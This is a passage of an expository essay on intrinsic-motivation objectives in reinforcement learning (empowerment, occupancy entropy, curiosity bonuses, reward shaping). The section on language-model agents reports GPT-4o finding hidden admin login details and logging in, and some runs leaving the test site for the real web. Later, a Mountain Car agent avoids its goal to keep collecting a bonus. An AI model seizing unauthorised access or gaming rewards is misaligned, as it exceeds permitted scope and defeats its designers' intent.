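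Now let the codes be places, and fix the decoder in advance. It always guesses that the code is near the agent's present position, with probabilities that follow a bell curve of constant width σ. The logarithm of a bell curve is a negative squared distance, so the objective becomes

−(1/σ²) ‖z − s‖² + constant.

This is the standard reward for reaching a place z. With σ set to 1, a robot with the code "cell 5" loses four units of reward in cell 3, one in cell 4 and none in cell 5. Choi and colleagues conclude that goal-conditioned learning, in which an agent practises reaching whatever goal it receives, is variational empowerment with a fixed decoder.

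Choi and colleagues' result makes goal-reaching a special case of variational empowerment. It also makes the difference between a reward and a rule more exact. With a fixed decoder, the reward for "cell 5" stays the same after someone builds a wall that stops the robot from getting there, whereas a learned decoder makes the reward depend on which results the agent can produce. The fixed decoder usually gives a very loose bound on the mutual information, but they note that it trains reliably because its reward never changes.

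They also tried a compromise in which the agent learned only the width of the bell curve in each direction. In a simulation where wind disturbed movement in one of two directions, the learned width was 0.37 in the calm direction and 1.65 in the windy one. Missing the goal in the windy direction therefore reduced the reward much less than missing it in the calm one, so the agent concentrated on the direction it could control. In a version with ten directions, the agent reached goals in a calm direction faster than a standard goal-reaching agent.

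A waiting game connects goals to empowerment in its original sense. Suppose the robot chooses a cell to wait in, someone then names one of the five cells at random, and the robot earns a point if it reaches that cell within two steps. Without the wall, it always succeeds from cell 3, 80 per cent of the time from cell 2 and 60 per cent from cell 1. Two-step empowerment ranks the cells in the same order as this game, with or without the wall. An ordinary task can therefore produce the same choice of cell as a drive for control, just as scored forecasts produced the same listening as curiosity.

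The match depends on the person being equally likely to name any cell. If the wall is up and the person names cell 5 nine times in ten, the robot should wait in cell 4 or 5, where it has less empowerment.

### Choices inside the rule

Someone has to specify the rule before it can produce a table, and each choice they make in doing so affects what the agent seeks. One choice is how far ahead to look. Belikov describes an environment where an agent makes two binary choices and then sees only whether they differed. Neither action has a visible effect on its own, so empowerment is zero for each step but 1 bit for the two together.

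Another choice is whether to count final positions or whole paths. *Goal Revelation* and Magrans de Abril and Kanai both use paths. From cell 3 without the wall, the robot can take nine different two-step paths, which gives 3.17 bits instead of 2.32 for final positions. With the wall in place, cells 1, 2 and 3 tie on final positions, but cell 2 has the most paths, seven compared with five for each of the other two. Paths also simplify the calculation, since the number of two-step paths from a cell is the total number of one-step paths from the cells the robot can move to next. Final positions do not add up like this because different paths can end in the same cell. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle* therefore had to solve a separate problem for every state.

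Empowerment needs no task, but someone, or evolution, must still decide which differences count, and this choice of sensor comes closest to choosing a goal. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a term that selects which parts of the future state an agent tries to control. The block-building agents counted only their own positions, so they built things that helped them move around. Salge and colleagues expect that agents able to sense the blocks around them would build other structures.

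In a continuous world, the capacity can be infinite, because a perfectly precise movement could carry unlimited information. *C-STEP* (2026) avoids this by assuming a small, constant amount of noise. The noise lowers every state's score equally, so it doesn't affect which state is best.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) makes a more fundamental change, scoring a planned sequence of actions by how much variations around the plan would affect the outcome. The actions used to measure control then come from the same distribution as the actions the agent carries out, which blurs the distinction between what the agent could do and what it will do.

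### Measuring language-model agents

Recent work also uses empowerment to measure agents that were not built to seek it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the "effective empowerment" of language models that browse the web, use software tools and play text games. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The actions come from the agent's own policy, so the measure omits the maximum in the original formula.

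Song and colleagues' method turns each text observation into a list of numbers. It trains networks to recognise which later observation belongs with the present one, once given the agent's action and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the action affects what happens later. In a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, they could calculate the true values, and the estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the true values did.

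They also compared effective empowerment with the channel capacity. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum, and so did their rewards. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, the agents had the same actions available but used them less effectively, and their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

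Effective empowerment therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. A robot that always moves right has 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment in cell 3 but an effective empowerment of 0. A language model that always received the same task and always responded in the same way would also score 0, however skilled it was. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different tasks, which made the agents' actions vary.

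In WebArena, a benchmark of realistic web tasks, effective empowerment rose with reward on three of the four types of site. On the fourth, a shop, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. In one set of tasks, a model scored high on empowerment partly because 40 per cent of its runs left the test site for the real web, where it had plenty of influence but could not complete the task. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages.

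The measure did identify one important moment. When Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration page, GPT-4o with a short memory found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored an average of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. Logging in earned no reward, but it gave the agent access to much more of the site.

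## Visiting every state equally often: where the reduction fails

A robot that seeks two-step empowerment settles in the middle of its five-cell corridor, but another robot might aim to spend equal time in every cell. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed this kind of aim for agents that have no reward signal and need to find out what is possible in their environment. The agent maximises H(d), the entropy of its occupancy d, the distribution over states that its policy produces.

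In the corridor, entropy is highest when the robot spends a fifth of its time in each cell, which gives ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current cell ends up either standing in one cell or shuttling between two neighbours, so its long-run entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the robot moves left or right with equal probability, and stays put when a move would take it past an end, its long-run entropy reaches 1.61 nats.

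Information gain and empowerment both became fixed utilities over histories once we fixed the prior or the dynamics. Occupancy entropy does not.

### One choice between left and right

Suppose the robot makes a single choice in its life, to turn left or right at a junction. If it turns left with probability p, the entropy of its occupancy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is 0 if the robot always goes the same way, 0.50 if it goes left 80 per cent of the time, and at its maximum of 0.69 if it goes left half the time.

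There are only two histories here, so a utility over histories consists of two numbers, U(left) and U(right). Its expected value is p U(left) + (1 − p) U(right), which is linear in p. If one number is higher, the robot should always go in that direction. If they are equal, every p is equally good, so no choice of U(left) and U(right) makes 50/50 the only best policy.

The robot's preferences break the independence axiom of expected utility, which rules out preferring a coin toss between two equally good options to either option. Going left for certain and going right for certain both score 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 0.69.

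This alone doesn't show that the robot has no goal. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it and still much prefer to toss a coin. Fairness is a recognisable aim, though not an expected utility over who gets the sweet. But this kind of preference causes trouble once the coin has landed, because a parent who looks only at what will happen from now on will again prefer a toss to handing over the sweet. To stop, the parent has to remember that the losing child could have won. The robot likewise has to give weight to the turn it didn't take.

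Giving the robot a real coin, so that the toss becomes part of its history, doesn't rescue the reduction. A utility of 1 for "heads, left" and "tails, right", and 0 otherwise, makes the robot go each way half the time. But a robot that goes right on heads and left on tails spreads its visits just as evenly and gets 0. No utility makes both of these policies better than both "always left" and "always right". The two even policies together use each of the four combinations of coin and turn once, and so do the two uneven ones, so both pairs have the same total expected utility. The same arithmetic rules out Markov rewards in the two-state task of Abel and colleagues, but there a longer memory solves the problem.

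### A second player who changes the reward

An ordinary expected reward, Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), is linear in the occupancy d. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of problems, in which the agent minimises a convex function f of its occupancy. Maximising entropy belongs to this class because negative entropy is convex. The paper's first lemma states that for some environments and some choices of f, no fixed reward on states and actions has exactly the same best occupancies as f.

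The proof uses the standard result that every fixed reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy, which appears in the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026). But in some environments, no deterministic policy maximises entropy. The junction is one of them, and there the argument goes further than the lemma by ruling out every utility over histories as well as every reward on states and actions.

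Zahavy and colleagues nonetheless call reward "enough", because any algorithm for ordinary rewards can solve these problems as part of a larger procedure. They turn the problem into a game in which a second player sets the rewards and the agent maximises them. For entropy, we can picture the second player as a forecaster who knows the robot's policy and writes down a probability q for each room. The robot then earns −ln q(s), which is larger when it enters a room that the forecaster thought unlikely. The forecaster does best by writing down the robot's true occupancy, so

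H(d) = min over q of −Σ_s d(s) ln q(s).

This is the identity that turned curiosity into forecasting, with the sign reversed. The curious robot was rewarded for forecasting well, whereas this robot is rewarded when someone else forecasts badly. If it always goes left, the forecaster gives left a probability of 1 and the robot gets no reward. If it goes each way half the time, the forecaster's best option is to give each room a probability of one half, and the robot gets a reward of 0.69 whichever way it goes.

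To find the 50/50 policy, the two players take turns. In each round, the forecaster predicts the average of the robot's past occupancies, and the robot picks its best policy against that forecast. Suppose the robot has gone left in two rounds and right in one. Left earns −ln ⅔, or 0.41, and right earns −ln ⅓, or 1.10, so it goes right. It has then gone each way twice, so both rooms earn 0.69 and it may choose either. If it goes left, the next forecast gives left 0.6, and it goes right again. Its policy in each round is deterministic, but the average over all rounds approaches 50/50. With suitable algorithms for both players, the shortfall after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K.

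Once the forecast has settled, each room gives a reward of 0.69. A new robot that received only this final reward would have no reason to divide its visits, since always going left would earn just as much. The original robot splits its visits evenly because the reward changes in response to where it goes. No reward taken from a single point in the process and held fixed would require an even split.

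Hazan and colleagues use a similar method. Their algorithm estimates the current occupancy, uses the slope of the entropy at that point as the next reward, and adds the resulting policy to a mixture. To run the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it from then on. A robot could therefore get a perfect score by tossing a coin once at the start and turning the same way every time after that.

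Averages are also awkward when the policies are neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally give a network that averages their behaviour. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove a guarantee for the last policy their algorithm produces, so an engineer can deploy that one. The guarantee holds even when exploration has to respect a convex constraint, such as a limit on total cost or on how far the agent may depart from an expert's behaviour. The proof covers finite environments, and they also tested the method on two continuous-control tasks. But the algorithm still recalculates what they call "pseudo-rewards" from the estimated occupancy at every step, so the policy has no fixed reward to maximise.

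### Whether a changing reward is still a reward

The rule −ln d(s) is arguably still a reward function. It never changes, and the agent can use the same learning algorithm that other agents use. Empowerment's table of rewards also changed when someone built a wall.

In a given building, empowerment scores every policy with the same table, while occupancy entropy scores each policy with its own. Under occupancy entropy, going left is worth 0 to a robot that always goes left, 0.22 to one that does so 80 per cent of the time and 0.69 to one that tosses a fair coin. All three may have the same history on a particular morning, so the value also depends on walks not taken, which the history claim rules out.

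One can force the reduction by recording the policy in the history, as in "went left, having chosen at even odds", and giving that entry a utility of 0.69. But if histories include policies, every way of scoring policies is a utility over histories, so the claim no longer excludes anything.

An ordinary goal can make 50/50 the only best policy if someone reacts to the robot's habits. Suppose the robot guards two doors and can check one each night, and a burglar who has studied it tries whichever door it checks less often. If the robot checks the first door with probability p, it catches the burglar with a probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at one half. Its utility is fixed at 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and only the burglar's behaviour depends on its policy. Nobody reacts to the exploring robot in this way, because its forecaster is only a mathematical device.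 "A reward function in disguise" therefore fairly describes how the exploring robot learns, but not what it maximises.

### What one robot actually visits

Defenders of the reduction can reply that occupancy is an odd thing to care about, because nobody observes an occupancy, only the places a robot has been. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trader who runs a strategy once and wants it to do well that time, whatever its average over imaginary repetitions. The paper therefore scores each finished history by the states it contains and then averages the scores.

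Let d_h be the share of time that history h spends in each state. Hazan and colleagues' objective is H(E[d_h]), the entropy of the average. The single-lifetime objective is E[H(d_h)], the average of the entropies, and it satisfies the history claim with U(h) = H(d_h). Because entropy is concave, E[H(d_h)] is never larger than H(E[d_h]). The table compares them for a robot that passes the junction on four mornings.

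| Policy | Entropy of the occupancy | Expected entropy of the actual visits |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once and keep to that side | 0.69 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every morning | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Alternate between left and right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Alternating is deterministic, but the robot has to remember which way it went last. In the corridor, it could sweep from end to end and pause for one step at each end, visiting every cell twice in ten steps. Memory doesn't help with the occupancy objective, because every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy.

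Mutti and colleagues turn the single-lifetime objective into an ordinary reward by including the whole history in the state. The reward is 0 until the last step, when it equals the entropy of the visits. Standard planning methods can solve this problem, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. In a test with three states and six steps, the best policy for this objective visited the states evenly in every run. The best policy for occupancy chose actions at random in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.

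The reply works for anyone who cares about actual visits, which probably includes most engineers who use these methods to collect varied training data. If they pool the data from n runs, they get one long history. Mutti and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth objectives, the loss from using the occupancy policy instead of the best one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Occupancy entropy is then a convenient approximation to a utility over histories.

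But the reply replaces the original objective with a different one. The robot that tosses a single coin gets full marks on the original objective and zero on the single-lifetime version. The single-lifetime version therefore doesn't capture the objective of someone who, like the parent, cares about the chances themselves.

### Skills and imitation

The same problem arises in skill discovery, where an agent learns several behaviours, or skills, that a decoder can tell apart. Zahavy and colleagues show that the well-known method DIAYN scores a set of skills by how far, on average, each skill's occupancy diverges from that of all the skills together.

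With two skills, two rooms and no randomness, the score is 0.69 if the skills go to different rooms and 0 if they go to the same one. The best arrangements are deterministic, so the difficulty no longer comes from requiring the agent to act at random. It arises because the left room's value to one skill depends on where the other skill goes. By the same arithmetic as with the coin, no fixed reward on skills and rooms can rank both arrangements with different rooms above both arrangements with the same room.

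A fixed reward can favour one of the good arrangements, such as the first skill going left and the second going right. Training tends to produce something like this, because once the decoder has learned that the first skill goes left, that skill gets a steady reward for going left. The agent can therefore end up with two ordinary destinations, although none were assigned at the start.

The guarantee from Zahavy and colleagues is for problems that minimise a convex function, so it doesn't cover DIAYN, which maximises one. Minimising DIAYN's function instead, with the agent and the expert in place of the two skills, gives the objective of GAIL, a method for imitating an expert.

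The history claim also fails for imitation, even though someone sets that task from outside. If an expert goes left 70 per cent of the time, a robot that has to match the expert's occupancy must do the same, and no utility over histories makes that 70/30 split the only best policy. Two intrinsic objectives don't have this problem. Empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's own policy, and the entropy-seeking agents that followed Orseau's design measure surprise against a fixed prior over environments rather than their own habits. The failure of the history claim therefore can't be what separates drives from goals.

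### Food as a means to keep moving

Rubén Moreno-Bote and his co-workers have built a theory of behaviour on such objectives. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose a "maximum occupancy principle", by which agents aim to occupy as wide a range of future paths (sequences of actions and states) as they can. On this view, food, money and other rewards are means of continuing to move. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the traditional idea that curiosity evolved because it helps animals obtain rewards.

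The return for a path is

−Σ_t γ^t [α ln π(a_t | s_t) + β ln p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)],

where γ is the discount factor, α is positive and β is at least 0. The β term is larger for improbable results. It depends only on the dynamics, so once those are fixed it is an ordinary reward. The α term is larger for actions that the agent was unlikely to choose, so it contains the agent's own policy. At the junction, with α = 1 and β = 0, the expected return from the single choice is H(p), and the counterexample applies unchanged.

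Unlike the entropy of the occupancy, this objective is a sum over steps, so standard planning equations still work. With α = 1 and β = 0, the value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(γ E[V(s′)]),

and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γ E[V(s′)]), where s′ is the state that follows.

If γ is 0.9 and the robot is in a room where it will always have two harmless actions, the value of the room is 10 ln 2, or 6.93. At the top of a staircase, the robot has one action that leads into that room and another that sends it down the stairs and breaks it. A broken robot has only one action, doing nothing, so its value is 0. The robot takes the stairs with probability 1/(1 + 2⁹), or one in 513. It usually avoids them even though there is no penalty for breaking, but it still takes them occasionally because a small chance of falling adds a little variety. A robot that earned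 1 for each step it survived would never take the stairs under its best policy.

In simulations, this trade-off produced behaviour that looks purposeful. In a building with food in each of its four rooms, an agent that maximised occupancy stored energy and roamed through all the rooms. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to the food. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time. In another test, a simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to get at the food behind it. The mouse that maximised occupancy circled about equally often in both directions, while one that received a reward of 1 for each step it survived went clockwise in about 90 per cent of its circuits.

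Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that rewards are means and not ends. This is true of food in their model, since food is not part of the return and matters only because an agent without energy cannot move. But charging a battery is also a means for a robot that does it to deliver parcels. Food is a means whenever the objective is something else, whether or not that objective is a reward.

They also say that they "abandon the idea" of maximising extrinsic reward, by which they mean a reward that depends on neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. They call occupancy itself the agent's intrinsic reward, and they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a standard reward-learning algorithm whose external reward they set to zero. So the agent still maximises a reward, though one that changes with its policy. In *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized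 reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023), the two kinds appear in one formula:

R_π(s, a) = r(s, a) − α ln π(a | s) − β ln p_π(s).

The first term is an ordinary reward, the second favours rare actions, and the third favours states that the agent rarely visits. If r is a reward for food, food and variety are both ends, and the weights determine how much each counts. Setting r to zero makes food only a means, but nothing in the mathematics requires that choice.

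The behavioural evidence is also weaker than the contrast between the agents suggests. The rival agents were given a simple reward for either eating or staying alive. A utility for the variety of places visited in one lifetime might have made them roam too, but no fixed utility could make circling either way with equal probability the only optimal policy. The simulations show that a single objective can produce both wandering and food-seeking, but not that animals have this objective.

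The principle also depends on how the designer lists the actions. With β = 0, a room with two extra buttons that do nothing is worth more than the same room without them, because the robot has more ways to act unpredictably. Empowerment would ignore such buttons. Measuring the agent's randomness relative to a uniform choice among the available actions would correct for this, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the agent then becomes a random walker, even next to states it can never leave.

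*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* extends the theory to agents that can't see the whole state. In its main simulations, two food sources are in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, and the agent must visit a source to learn whether it is full. The return now depends on the agent's belief as well as its policy, but with β set to 0 it includes no reward for information. The maximum-occupancy agent went back and forth between the two sources, while the active-inference and empowerment agents mostly stayed near one. Knowing where the food is has only instrumental value for the maximum-occupancy agent, whereas the active-inference agent's objective also rewards it for reducing its uncertainty.

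## The curiosity bonus: reward for information as a means to a task

Most engineers who make an agent curious want it to get better at something else. Suppose our robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel to an office on the top floor and 0 for everything else. If it starts by moving at random, it may never reach that office, and then it has no reward to learn from. The usual remedy is to add a bonus at every step, so that the robot learns from the total

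R(s, a, s′) + F(h).

Here R is the task reward and F is the bonus, which can depend on the robot's whole history h. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes two common types of bonus. Novelty bonuses are larger in states the agent has seldom visited, and prediction-error bonuses are larger when the agent is bad at predicting the results of its actions.

Deepak Pathak and three colleagues proposed a well-known prediction-error bonus in 2017. As Lidayan, Dennis and Russell explain in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), one network condenses each state s into a short description e(s), and another uses the present description and the action to predict the next description, ê(s′). The bonus is the squared error,

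F = (η/2) ‖ê(s′) − e(s′)‖²,

where η sets its size. As the predictions improve, familiar corridors earn less and the robot moves on. The descriptions come from training a network to work out which action led from one state to the next, so they should keep only what the robot can influence. Leaves blowing outside a window should therefore earn it very little.

### The noisy television

A television that shows a random picture whenever the robot presses a button gets past this filter, because the button does change the picture. Like the flickering lamp that the agent in Schmidhuber's early design kept watching, the television never becomes predictable, so the robot may keep pressing the button instead of delivering parcels.

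Lidayan and colleagues reproduced the problem with eight states in a row and a task reward only at the far end. Two states near the start represented television pictures, and pressing the button in either one led to one of the two at random. The agent's model predicted every other move correctly after seeing it once, but mispredicted the television half the time. With their settings, the agent therefore earned an average bonus of η/4 per step for as long as it watched. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television and collected almost no task reward.

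In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having a network predict features of the present state instead of the next one. A television with a few pictures then becomes familiar, but one with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the robot watching. This bonus can also give the robot little reward for exploring a place that looks familiar but works in an unfamiliar way.

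All these bonuses depend on what the learner has already seen. A learner can earn a large bonus for visiting a storeroom on Monday and almost none on Friday, even if nothing in the storeroom has changed. The total reward is therefore not a function of world states, and the world claim fails. The history claim still holds if we fix the networks' starting weights and the way they train, because the history then determines the bonus. The weights function as a belief, although they need not correspond to any probability distribution over ways the world might be.

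### Learning as a decision problem

Lidayan and colleagues study when such a bonus helps by comparing the learner with one that explores perfectly. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, an idea that dates from 1959. The agent starts with a prior over the environments it might be in, and each state of the new process is a pair (s, h), where s is the agent's physical situation and h is its history. A learning algorithm is a policy for this process, since it chooses an action for each pair. The best algorithm has the highest expected task reward over the agent's whole life, including the time spent learning.

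Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each bite is worth 21. Moving to a neighbouring bush loses it 5, as does moving back. One time in ten, the bush is worth 150 a bite, and otherwise it is worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05, or 420. If the caterpillar tries the bush, it can stay there for good when there is food, which is worth 3,000, or return to the weed for good when there is none. The value of this plan is

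−5 + 0.95 [0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (−0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420)] ≈ 600.

The caterpillar should therefore try the bush, even though its reward depends only on food and travel. But if the discount factor is 0.8, the plan is worth about 100 and staying is worth 105. The best caterpillar then never finds out what is on the bush, because it values information only as a means to reward.

Many common learning algorithms, as Lidayan and colleagues model them, have the same weakness as standard active inference. They plan as if they could not change the plan later. A caterpillar that plans this way values going to the bush at 280, because it assumes it would stay there for the rest of its life, and nine times in ten the bush is empty. It values staying on the weed at 420, so it stays.

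A bonus can make up for this. If the caterpillar expects a one-off bonus of 150 for its first bite of the bush, the value of going there rises from 280 to 422.5, and it goes. After that bite it knows what the bush is worth and makes the right choice without another bonus. But with the same bonus, it would also go to the bush when the discount factor is 0.8 and the trip isn't worth making.

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a state and history into two parts:

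V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀),

where h₀ is the history at the start. The part in brackets is the value of information, the difference that the agent's experience makes to what it can expect. The other part, the value of opportunity, is what the same physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. On the weed, the caterpillar's value of opportunity is 600. Learning that the bush has food raises its total to 2,845, so the information is worth 2,245. Learning that the bush is empty lowers its total to 420, so by this definition the information is worth −180, even though it saves the caterpillar a wasted trip. The average over both kinds of news is 62.5.

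They then sort bonuses by which part of the value each one signals. Novelty, prediction error and information gain signal the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a known goal signals opportunity, and so does a penalty for surprise. Such a penalty can keep a driverless car away from erratic drivers before it has had an accident. They place empowerment in both groups because it is the entropy of the agent's actions minus the uncertainty about the action given its result. The first term encourages the agent to try more actions, and the second steers it away from places where its actions have no predictable effect.

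A bonus misleads the agent when it doesn't match the value it is supposed to signal. Random pictures, for example, produce prediction error but no information that could increase the task reward. A penalty for surprise could send a driverless taxi on a detour around Times Square to avoid the unpredictable adverts. On this view, curiosity corrects an agent's misjudgment of its prospects, so an agent that judged them perfectly would not need it.

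### A bonus that adds no goal

If the bonus is only a correction, the designer wants it to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a type of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number for how desirable each state is, and rewards the agent with γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the history as well, so the bonus for extending h to h′ is

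F = γφ(h′) − φ(h).

The discounted bonuses over an endless life then add up to

[γφ(h₁) − φ(h₀)] + γ[γφ(h₂) − φ(h₁)] + γ²[γφ(h₃) − φ(h₂)] + … = −φ(h₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This requires γ to be below 1 and the potential to stay within fixed limits. The starting potential is the same for every policy, so every policy receives the same total bonus and the best policy doesn't change. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment where it changes which learning algorithm is best.

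Information gain has almost the same form. Suppose the robot has one bit of uncertainty about whether a storeroom is on the left or the right. Let the potential φ be the negative entropy of its belief, which is −1 before the robot finds out and 0 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are as follows.

| When the robot finds out | Total of φ(h′) − φ(h) | Total of γφ(h′) − φ(h) |
|---|---|---|
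| First step | 1 | 1 |
| Sixth step | 0.59 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 1 |

With the potential-based bonus, the robot receives 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 at every step while it is ignorant. If it never finds out, these bonuses add up to exactly what it would have received for finding out immediately.

Now suppose that looking for the storeroom would lose the robot 0.3 of its reward for parcels, and that knowing where it is would never help with a delivery. A robot that receives plain information gain should look immediately, because it gains 1 and loses 0.3. A robot with the potential-based bonus should not look at all. The difference comes from rewriting information gain as

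φ(h′) − φ(h) = [γφ(h′) − φ(h)] + (1 − γ)φ(h′).

Information gain is a potential-based bonus plus a penalty for remaining uncertain, which here is 0.1 for each step that ends with one bit of uncertainty. The robot can reduce the penalty by becoming less uncertain, so information gain gives it a reason to reduce uncertainty for its own sake.

When γ is 1, the penalty disappears and the two formulas are identical, so Lidayan and colleagues count undiscounted information gain as potential-based. But over a life of fixed length, the robot then prefers to end its life certain, as the knowledge-seeker does. To remove this incentive, the designer has to set the final potential to 0. The last step then gives a bonus of 1 to a robot that never found the storeroom and 0 to one that did, so their totals are equal again. Lidayan and colleagues set the final potential to 0 in their bandit experiment, where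 each agent's life lasted ten steps.

The potential-based bonus shows that something can have the form of a reward without being a goal. The history determines its value at each step, and an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the sum. But an agent with no other reward would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

### What the bonus does during learning

A bonus with a constant total can still help an agent that has not yet learned what each policy is worth. It can reward the robot for its first step towards the stairs, long before the first delivery. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) cites a proof that such a bonus is equivalent to giving the agent different starting estimates, which it gradually replaces with what it learns.

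Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a problem with two levers, one of which gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. An agent had ten pulls to find and use the better lever. An outer program improved the agent's strategy over many such problems, and only this program received the bonus. At first the agents switched levers too much. To correct this, Lidayan and colleagues set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever first gave it a reward. The agents then learned more quickly to stay with a winning lever and still ended up with the best strategy.

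When the researchers used the count itself as the bonus, the agents ended up with a worse strategy. One in ten winning first pulls comes from the poor lever. In those cases, switching to the better lever would increase the expected task reward by 0.8 per pull, but staying adds 1 to the bonus at that step and every later step, so the agents got more combined reward by staying.

Their second test used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must first back up one side of a valley to gain enough momentum to reach a flag on the other. The agent lost 1 at each step, and each attempt ended at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses over ten training runs each:

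- *Distance from the valley floor as a direct reward.* The car climbed higher early in training, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the flag so that it could go on collecting the bonus.
- *Distance as a potential.* The agent didn't learn to avoid the flag, but it learned no faster than without a bonus. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back.
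- *The greatest distance reached so far in training as a potential.* The agent learned to reach the flag sooner and continued to do so.

The greatest distance carries over from one attempt to the next, so the bonuses within a single attempt don't cancel completely. Lidayan and colleagues cover this case with a separate proof for potentials that never fall and have an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually level off, and after that it can give no policy more than a tiny advantage.

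Potential-based shaping also solves the television problem. Two potentials replace the prediction-error bonus. One measures how unfamiliar a state is under a fixed model, and the other is the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of moves. Watching television cannot improve that accuracy indefinitely, and staying in an unfamiliar state earns (γ − 1)φ, which is negative. The agent reached the task reward sooner than it did without a bonus and didn't get stuck.

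These guarantees concern the best policy under the combined reward, and a neural network may never find that policy. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews bonuses that change as the agent learns, and describes the relationship between the bonus's rate of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

### The best reward for a limited agent

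An agent that cannot find the best policy may do better with a reward that changes which policy is best. Singh and colleagues made this argument by comparing evolution with a designer. They start with a fitness function, which gives a number to an agent's whole life, such as how many worms it ate. For a particular agent and range of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it:

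r* = argmax over r of E[fitness(h)],

where h is the life that results from learning with reward r. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly. The question is whether it does better.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from that square. Once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a model that treats what it sees now as the whole state. As a result, it can't keep track of which corridors it has checked, and it expects food where it found food before.

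The candidate rewards had the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. The second term is 0 if it took that action there on the previous step, and 0.9 if it did so ten steps ago. Singh and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and averaged the results over 200 simulated lives of 10,000 steps.

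| Reward | Weight on eating, β₁ | Weight on exploring, β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random did. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to exploring as to eating.

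Singh and colleagues point out that a potential-based bonus could not have done this. Its effect fades as the agent learns, but this bird has to keep exploring all its life because the worms keep moving. Potential-based bonuses therefore suit an agent that can eventually find the best policy without help, but not this bird.

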